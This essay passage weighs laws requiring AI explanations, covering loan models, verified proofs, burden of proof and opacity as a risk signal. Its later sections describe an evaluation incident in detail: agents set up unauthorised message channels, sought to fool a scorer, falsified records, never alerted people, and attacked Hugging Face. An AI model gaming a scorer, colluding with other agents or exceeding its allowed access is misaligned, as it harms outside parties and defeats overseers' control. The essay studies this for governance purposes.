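| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
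| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the opposing king, though the manoeuvre seems to waste time. AlphaZero can later sacrifice its queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

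The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it cannot be much more than that because only four players took part and no similar group studied other positions for comparison. The players may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had simply learned to look for strange moves.

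The researchers had also chosen concepts that another AI could learn. The results therefore suggest that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but do not show how much. The 97.6 per cent figure does not measure what people cannot learn, because that test used a program as the learner and many of the rejected candidates may have applied to only one position.

The grandmasters learned from examples, not from a statement of AlphaZero's reasons. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of the concepts but warned that these might not capture the concepts' full depth. A refused borrower could not learn about her case by studying dozens of similar refusals, however good she was at learning from examples. A bank's experts might learn about it that way, and could then tell her what they had found.

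### Results that people can check without understanding

The other forecast is that people will not need explanations because they will be able to rely on results. In some fields they already can. Suppose a machine reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97. Someone factoring it by hand might try 22 smaller primes before reaching 83, but anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the machine tried every number, guessed, or used the fact that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

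Software can do the same for some mathematical proofs. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that claimed solutions to hundreds of open questions. Many came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI had published ten proofs in August with every step verified. A mathematician who trusts Lean can accept a verified theorem without understanding its proof, once she has checked that the formal statement expresses the theorem she cares about.

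In the October release, only about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Specialists can check a result without a formal version only by understanding the machine's argument, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results typically take months or years to review.

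Many mathematicians want to understand even the proofs that a computer has checked. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group consulted by OpenAI holds that machine-written arguments do not remove the need for human understanding. The explanation of how to factor 8,051 shows why mathematicians might care. Multiplying the factors confirms one answer, but someone who has learned to look for a difference of two squares can factor other numbers too. A regulator who needs only the right answer has less reason to ask for an explanation.

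### Decisions without a cheap check

In multiplication and formal proof, people agree beforehand on what a correct answer is, and checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Most decisions that explanation laws cover lack at least one of these features.

Public policy plans usually lack both a reliable test and an agreed measure of success. Suppose a government asks an AI system for a plan to halve child poverty in 20 years. Ministers can't run the country twice to compare the plan with an alternative, and by the time the results arrive, wages, migration and family size will have changed for other reasons. People also disagree about how much extra tax or lost economic growth the goal justifies. Before ministers commit to the plan, they need to know what it assumes about employers' behaviour and who would be worse off. They have to judge it mainly by an explanation of the reasoning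 behind it.

A bank can check a loan model's decisions against repayment only for the applicants it approves. If the model refuses someone who would have repaid, the bank never finds out, so the mistake isn't counted against the model. The model could wrongly reject careful people with seasonal jobs for years while its approved borrowers repaid almost perfectly. The bank could lend to some of those people as an experiment, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

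Whether a system's results are better also depends on how they are measured. A credit model might raise a bank's profits by refusing people who would repay but would borrow too little to earn the bank much interest. That model would be better by the bank's measure. An applicant who learned why it refused her could object to that measure, and she may be entitled to that explanation even if the decision was correct by every measure.

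### Why better systems can make explanation more useful

As systems improve, people lose one of their ordinary ways of catching mistakes, noticing that they would have decided differently. Suppose a loan officer judges applicants correctly 80 per cent of the time and the bank's model 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right only about 37 per cent of the time, so the officer should usually overrule it. If the model improves to 99 per cent, it is right in about 96 per cent of their disagreements, and an officer who kept overruling it would do much more harm than good.

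The model still makes a mistake in one case out of a hundred, and the officer's own opinion no longer helps him find it. He needs some other sign, such as a reason that rests on a debt the applicant has already paid. The experiments on loan officers and similar overseers give little reason to expect that explanations will reliably provide one. But the remaining errors become harder to find as results improve, which weakens the argument that good results make explanation unnecessary.

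A system's aims may also become harder to see. Yampolskiy warns that if people get used to accepting answers without an explanation, they will be unable to tell when the answers become wrong or manipulative. Sarkar imagines a recommendation system that learns to explain its suggestions in whatever way keeps people using it. In both cases, people might see only good results for a long time, because the system would be good at producing what they measured.

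This reply to the irrelevance argument shows that explanation is needed, but not that anyone can provide it. If people could not understand a system's reasons, a law requiring it to explain itself would produce only simplified or false accounts. The greater need for explanation would then be a reason to restrict the system's use, or to have people and other AI systems check its work in smaller steps.

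Some writers on AI governance accept that most people will not understand most decisions, but hold that someone involved in making them must. A patient may not understand the reasons for brain surgery, but her surgeon does, and can defend them to colleagues and answer for the decision. They argue that if nobody can do this for an AI system's decision, the person affected has to submit to an authority whose decision nobody can justify. They would require such a person for lending, hiring and medical care, but not for creative writing tools.

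Lithium is an awkward case for this rule because a doctor can defend prescribing it only by pointing to the trials. The rule is more plausible if it requires someone who can defend the decision with evidence, even if that evidence doesn't explain the mechanism. For a loan, that person would still have to know which facts counted against the applicant.

The rule also makes it much harder to establish that people will be unable to understand AI systems. Anyone making that forecast would have to show that no expert could follow the model, even with years of study and the help of other machines. Showing that ordinary applicants, or even most bank employees, cannot follow it would not be enough.

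### A duty that may lapse

Even if explanation eventually loses its point, it will not do so in every field at once. Computers surpassed the best chess players in the 1990s, but people still needed to know why a bank had refused them a loan. A system that writes research mathematics may still misread a tenant's rental history. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will outperform people at nearly everything, so a legislature cannot know how long a duty to explain will remain useful.

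A duty to explain can be worth its cost even if nobody knows when explanation will lose its point. Suppose a bank spends 2 million euros on a system for explaining refusals, and the explanations lead to corrections worth 500,000 euros a year to applicants, after running costs. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that explanation will lose its point, the system will be useful for five years on average, and the expected benefit is 2.5 million euros. At 50 per cent a year, it would be useful for only two years on average, and the expected benefit of 1 million euros would not cover the cost. Someone who thinks explanation will soon be irrelevant therefore has a good argument against expensive preparations, but a weaker one against a rule that banks can follow with the records they already keep.

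The forecast matters even less to the order in which lawmakers introduce duties. Suppose they can require either explanations or outcome testing this year, and will add the other next year. Explanations would prevent 3 million euros of harm a year until they lose their point, and testing would prevent 5 million a year indefinitely. Lawmakers should start with testing, because it prevents more harm in the first year, and both duties apply from the second year on whichever came first. If explanations prevented 6 million euros of harm a year, they should come first, even if they would lose their point after a decade.

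If lawmakers will pass only one law before turning to other matters, however, a duty that stays useful for longer has an advantage. A poorly written explanation rule might stay in force long after it had stopped helping anyone.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, would be a poor way to phase out the duty to explain. The legislature would have to guess the date, and a single date would end the duty for housing and hiring as well as for any field in which machines had become reliable. Companies that disliked the duty could also end it just by preventing a vote on renewal.

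A review clause keeps the law in force and requires officials to report on it at intervals. It suits this problem better because explanation could lose its point in two ways that call for different responses. If people gain an easy and reliable way to check some kind of decision, and nobody is owed the reason for it, the legislature can drop the duty to explain those decisions. If banks can no longer give true reasons that anyone understands, and nobody can check the results either, letting the duty lapse would remove a protection when people had no alternative. Officials would then have to decide whether to allow such systems to make those decisions at all.

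A review could examine each use separately. Officials could rerun sample decisions and count successful appeals. They could also look for harm among people the system turned away, since ordinary performance figures would miss it.

Sunset clauses make more sense for technical details than for the duty to give people the main reasons for a decision, which does not depend on any one technique. A rule that prescribes a particular attribution tool and comparison group could be out of date within a few years and should expire unless officials find that it still works.

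## Whether a lack of explanation is itself a sign of risk

Suppose a health inspector finds an unlabelled tin in a restaurant kitchen. She may forbid the cook to serve the food because nobody can show that it is safe, even if she doubts that it has gone off. A missing label makes spoiled food more likely if dishonest suppliers tear the labels off old stock, but not if labels fall off at random.

People who call unexplained AI dangerous often conflate two arguments. The burden-of-proof argument is that whoever cannot explain a system cannot show that it is safe, and so should not deploy it. The evidential argument is that a system nobody can explain is more likely to be dangerous. An inspector can accept the first while believing that the system she is inspecting is probably harmless.

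### Who has to show that a system is safe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI providers should have to show that their systems meet safety criteria before selling them. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) compares this to the existing rule for aircraft and medicines. Russell wrote "so be it" of the possibility that a provider could not show that its system met the criteria.

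Russell thinks explanation matters because a language model may have goals that nobody can identify while its internal workings remain a mystery. Models learn to imitate human writing, and people write with goals, such as winning an argument or finding a spouse, so he thinks models may acquire such goals too. His example is Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's search engine, which produced page after page about being in love with a journalist, no matter how often the journalist tried to change the subject.

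The rules Russell proposed do not require an explanation of a system's behavior. He would take a system off the market if it copied itself or broke into other computers, and an official can confirm that either happened without knowing why. He admitted that nobody could yet write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence, and that meeting his basic rules would not prove a system safe. A provider could in principle meet the burden of proof he proposed with any sufficiently good evidence.

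Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that tests alone cannot show that neural networks are safe. Engineers can generalize from crash tests because they know that force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 30. Drug trials similarly rely on theories about which differences between patients matter, such as body weight. Testers have no comparable theory for judging which requests to a chatbot are alike.

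In one thought experiment, a regulator tests a talking toy on a handful of requests, some of them dangerous. The toy refuses all the dangerous ones and passes. But those requests all happen to contain the word "help", and the safe ones do not, so the toy may have learned only to refuse requests with that word. It might then tell a child how to build a bomb if the child's request didn't include it. In a real case of misleading results, Russell's research group found that Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an unusual but legal style.

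If testers draw a large random sample from the toy's real conversations, the failure rate in the sample is a good estimate of the rate in similar conversations. Testers don't need to know how the toy works to do this, just as doctors didn't need to know how lithium works to find out that it helps. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. As with any outcome test, the estimate applies only to conditions like those tested, so an explanation is most valuable for situations testers have not sampled.

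Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more capable AI, set a much higher standard. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare language models with Deep Blue, an IBM chess program whose engineers could state exactly what every number in it meant. They guess that research on the insides of language models is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as advanced as it needs to be.

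In late 2024, the research lab Transluce examined a small Llama model that wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The researchers found activity associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

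Comparing AI systems with Deep Blue sets a demanding standard that does not quite fit the question of safety. Deep Blue's engineers knew what every number in it meant but could not have predicted its moves against Kasparov without running it. They had no reason to fear it because they knew it could only choose chess moves. Showing that an AI system is safe likewise requires knowing what it might try to do and what it is able to do, which is less than knowing what every weight means. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept even full understanding as sufficient, since seeing a dangerous aim inside a system does not tell anyone how to remove it.

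The software writer Martin Fowler applies the burden of proof to individual decisions. In *Instead of restricting AI and algorithms, make them explainable* (2024), he describes returning a rental car to the airport where he had collected it and being charged a one-way fee of more than 150 per cent of the rental price. The company's customer service agent could not explain the fee. Fowler thinks it reasonable to restrict AI tools that cannot explain their decisions until better ones exist. If a person follows a computer's suggestion, he would require them to justify the decision without citing the computer.

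Fowler would not demand a full account of every hotel price, but he thinks a seller should have to explain why one customer consistently pays more than another for the same goods. His argument is about correcting mistakes, and it would hold even if opaque software made fewer mistakes than people. He suspects that ordinary software, not AI, produced his own bill.

### The claim that the problem was solved

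A burden of proof achieves little if regulators take a company's word that it understands its system. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. It used this claim to defend openly released models against proposed safety rules. Its co-signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack.

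Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the internal workings of models, replied that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, conceded under pressure that it was untrue. Carmack said that he had not proofread the statement and that it was clearly incorrect. Bourgon told senators the opposite in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, writing that developers grow these systems more than they build them and have no real understanding of why they behave as they do.

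Researchers can now trace some outputs of commercial models, but the tools still miss much of the computation, so the claim would be false today as well. A regulator could have chosen a few outputs and asked anyone who made the claim to trace them, and that person would probably have failed within an afternoon.

### When opacity counts as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is dangerous once somebody has seen a particular sign:

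P(dangerous | sign) = P(sign | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(sign)

Here P(sign) is the share of all systems, safe or dangerous, that show the sign. Suppose 10 per cent of new systems are dangerous. If nobody can explain any of them, P(sign | dangerous) and P(sign) are both 1, and the probability of danger stays at 10 per cent. It also stays at 10 per cent whenever opacity is equally common in safe and dangerous systems.

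Now suppose a particular failure of explanation occurs in 60 per cent of dangerous systems and 20 per cent of safe ones. Among 1,000 systems, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure occurs | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Failure does not occur | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| All systems | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The failure raises the probability of danger from 10 to 25 per cent, but three out of four systems with the failure are still safe.

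Opacity can be a sign of risk when comparing different kinds of system. A readable model exposed the asthma rule, which a neural network would have hidden. A bank's opaque network may therefore be more likely to contain an undiscovered fault than a short table of credit rules. But all frontier models are largely opaque, so opacity can show which is worse only if it differs between models or between versions of one model.

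The figures of 60 and 20 per cent are invented. Nobody knows the true figures for any such sign, because there are too few confirmed cases of dangerous systems. Some researchers deliberately train models to have dangerous tendencies, and they could measure how often a sign appears in those models and in ordinary ones. The results would be a start, although planted faults may produce different signs from accidental ones.

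### Signs that differ between models

A fall in monitorability, such as OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, is one possible sign of risk, because the new version may be reasoning about things it does not write down. The fall could also have a harmless cause, such as developers training the model to write less because long reasoning is expensive. The more often safe models become harder to monitor for reasons like this, the weaker the evidence of risk.

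A bank or regulator could also watch how often a model's stated reasons fail when someone changes the inputs and reruns it. If the failure rate doubles after an update, the model has started to rely on a factor missing from its stated reasons. For loans, this would be a reason to check for discrimination before more unusual problems.

The limits of a measuring tool can cause a false alarm. Ameisen and colleagues' tools reproduced the activations of their small research model more accurately than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that is no reason to think Haiku is more dangerous. A fall in explainability between two versions of a model can be treated as a warning only if equally good tools were applied to both.

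Test behaviour that developers cannot explain may be a better sign of risk, because it reflects what the system did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. The failures showed that the earlier tests were a poor guide to this model, so its good results on them deserved less trust.

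Two signs together are stronger evidence than one, provided they are independent. If a system showed two independent failures, each with the rates in the table, the probability of danger would rise to 50 per cent. But one cause may produce both failures. A model that writes shorter reasoning, for example, will be harder to monitor and will also leave more out of its stated reasons, so counting these as two independent signs would exaggerate the danger.

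Any of these signs may also stop being useful once regulators penalise companies for it. If regulators delay models with low monitorability scores, developers will look for ways to raise the scores, and some of those ways will only make the reasoning look more open. Suppose developers reduce the failure rate among dangerous systems from 60 to 20 per cent without making any of them safer. The sign would then be equally common in safe and dangerous systems, so regulators could not use it to tell them apart.

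### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on many AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and submit a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

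OpenAI let two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

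The agents' reasoning revealed the motive for the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and had already worked out how to produce the secret string without using the specified flaw. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and they could have passed by submitting the string. An outsider who saw only the attack would probably have guessed that the agents wanted to steal answers.

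METR had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
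| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' conduct fits these labels fairly well. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only benefit others, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for going ahead. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but seldom about deceiving people.

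Much of this remains uncertain. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. They also found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. At least 96 records contained entries that agents had falsified. The ones METR noticed were obvious small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

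METR could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, an internal research model, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. The investigators also could not establish why agents worried about a scorer reading their actions but not their reasoning. METR suggests that training might have taught them to expect this. The investigation did not cover the cause in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The records therefore give a good account of what the agents were trying to achieve but explain little about why OpenAI's training produced agents willing to achieve it that way.

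### Whether better explanation would have given warning

Signs appeared well before the attack. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal server, and in its reasoning it described agents with different tasks using a bulletin board to help one another. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh server, which wiped the messages, and approved new experiments on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

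The agent of 26 June had described the problem in plain English, so nobody needed to decode its neurons. A person or program that read its reasoning and recognized its significance could have raised the alarm about two weeks before the attack. The attack came from an evaluation, but OpenAI said in a later update that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

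Opacity would have been a poor warning sign here, because the agents' reasoning was unusually frank. In the table's terms, this was a dangerous system without that failure. The unexplained behaviour was a much better sign. Agents had repeatedly set up channels that nobody had asked for, and a new server removed the messages but not the tendency to send them.

A deeper explanation might have helped with that tendency. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they readily took orders from one another. If developers had known in June that a particular kind of training made agents treat strangers' messages as instructions, they could have predicted that the message boards would return. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether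 the developer's planned remedies address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

An investigator called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence. It is a single case as evidence about explanation, and it mainly supports reading the explanations that developers already have.

### What a rule could do with the sign

A regulator who sees a warning sign has to weigh the harm of releasing a dangerous system against the cost of holding back a safe one. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, H the harm that holding it back would prevent if it is, and C the benefit that people would lose if it is not. Holding it back is worthwhile when

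p × H > (1 − p) × C

With the figures above, a system that shows the failure has p = 25 per cent, so holding it back is justified only if the harm H is more than 3 times the benefit C. For a system that does not show the failure, H must be more than 18 times C. The sign therefore changes the decision only when H is between 3 and 18 times C. If the possible harm is a thousand times the benefit, the regulator should hold back both systems. People who fear human extinction, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, see the harm as that large, so they do not need the evidential argument.

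The least burdensome way to use the sign is to trigger further testing. Suppose that regulators order extra tests for the 240 systems in the table that have the sign, and that these tests are right nine times out of ten. They would catch 54 of the 60 dangerous systems and wrongly fail 18 of the 180 safe ones. Blocking only the systems that failed would hold back a tenth as many safe systems as blocking every system with the sign. But the 40 dangerous systems without the sign would not get the extra tests, so regulators would still need ordinary testing.

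OpenAI has already acted in roughly this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after the attack, the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it started that run on 28 August. A company that decides for itself when to pause can also decide when it has enough evidence to proceed, and a competitor's next release gives it a reason to decide quickly. A law could require the company to satisfy someone else that the evidence is sufficient.

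One way to do so is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer breaks the claim of safety into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the ExploitGym test, one claim might have been that agents could not communicate with one another. The record from 26 June would have refuted it, and the developer would have had to repair the isolation or show that communication was harmless before restarting the agents.

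A safety case can make a developer address an unexplained result without requiring a full explanation of the model. If a model becomes harder to monitor, the developer can find the cause, or argue that the system could do little damage even with bad aims because it has no internet access. Safety cases have the same weakness as explanations given to borrowers. A company with enough at stake can write a persuasive case on thin evidence, so someone independent has to look for records that contradict it.

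Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. A rule triggered only by capability would treat two equally capable models alike, even if only one had behaved in tests as its developer predicted.

Barring the deployment of any system that shows the failure is the use with the greatest drawbacks. It would block 180 safe systems to stop 60 dangerous ones, and give developers the strongest reason to hide the failure. It could still be right for a system that controls something like a power grid, where one incident could do enormous harm. A bar on deployment would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of it. To prevent such an attack, a rule would have to cover testing and training inside the company.
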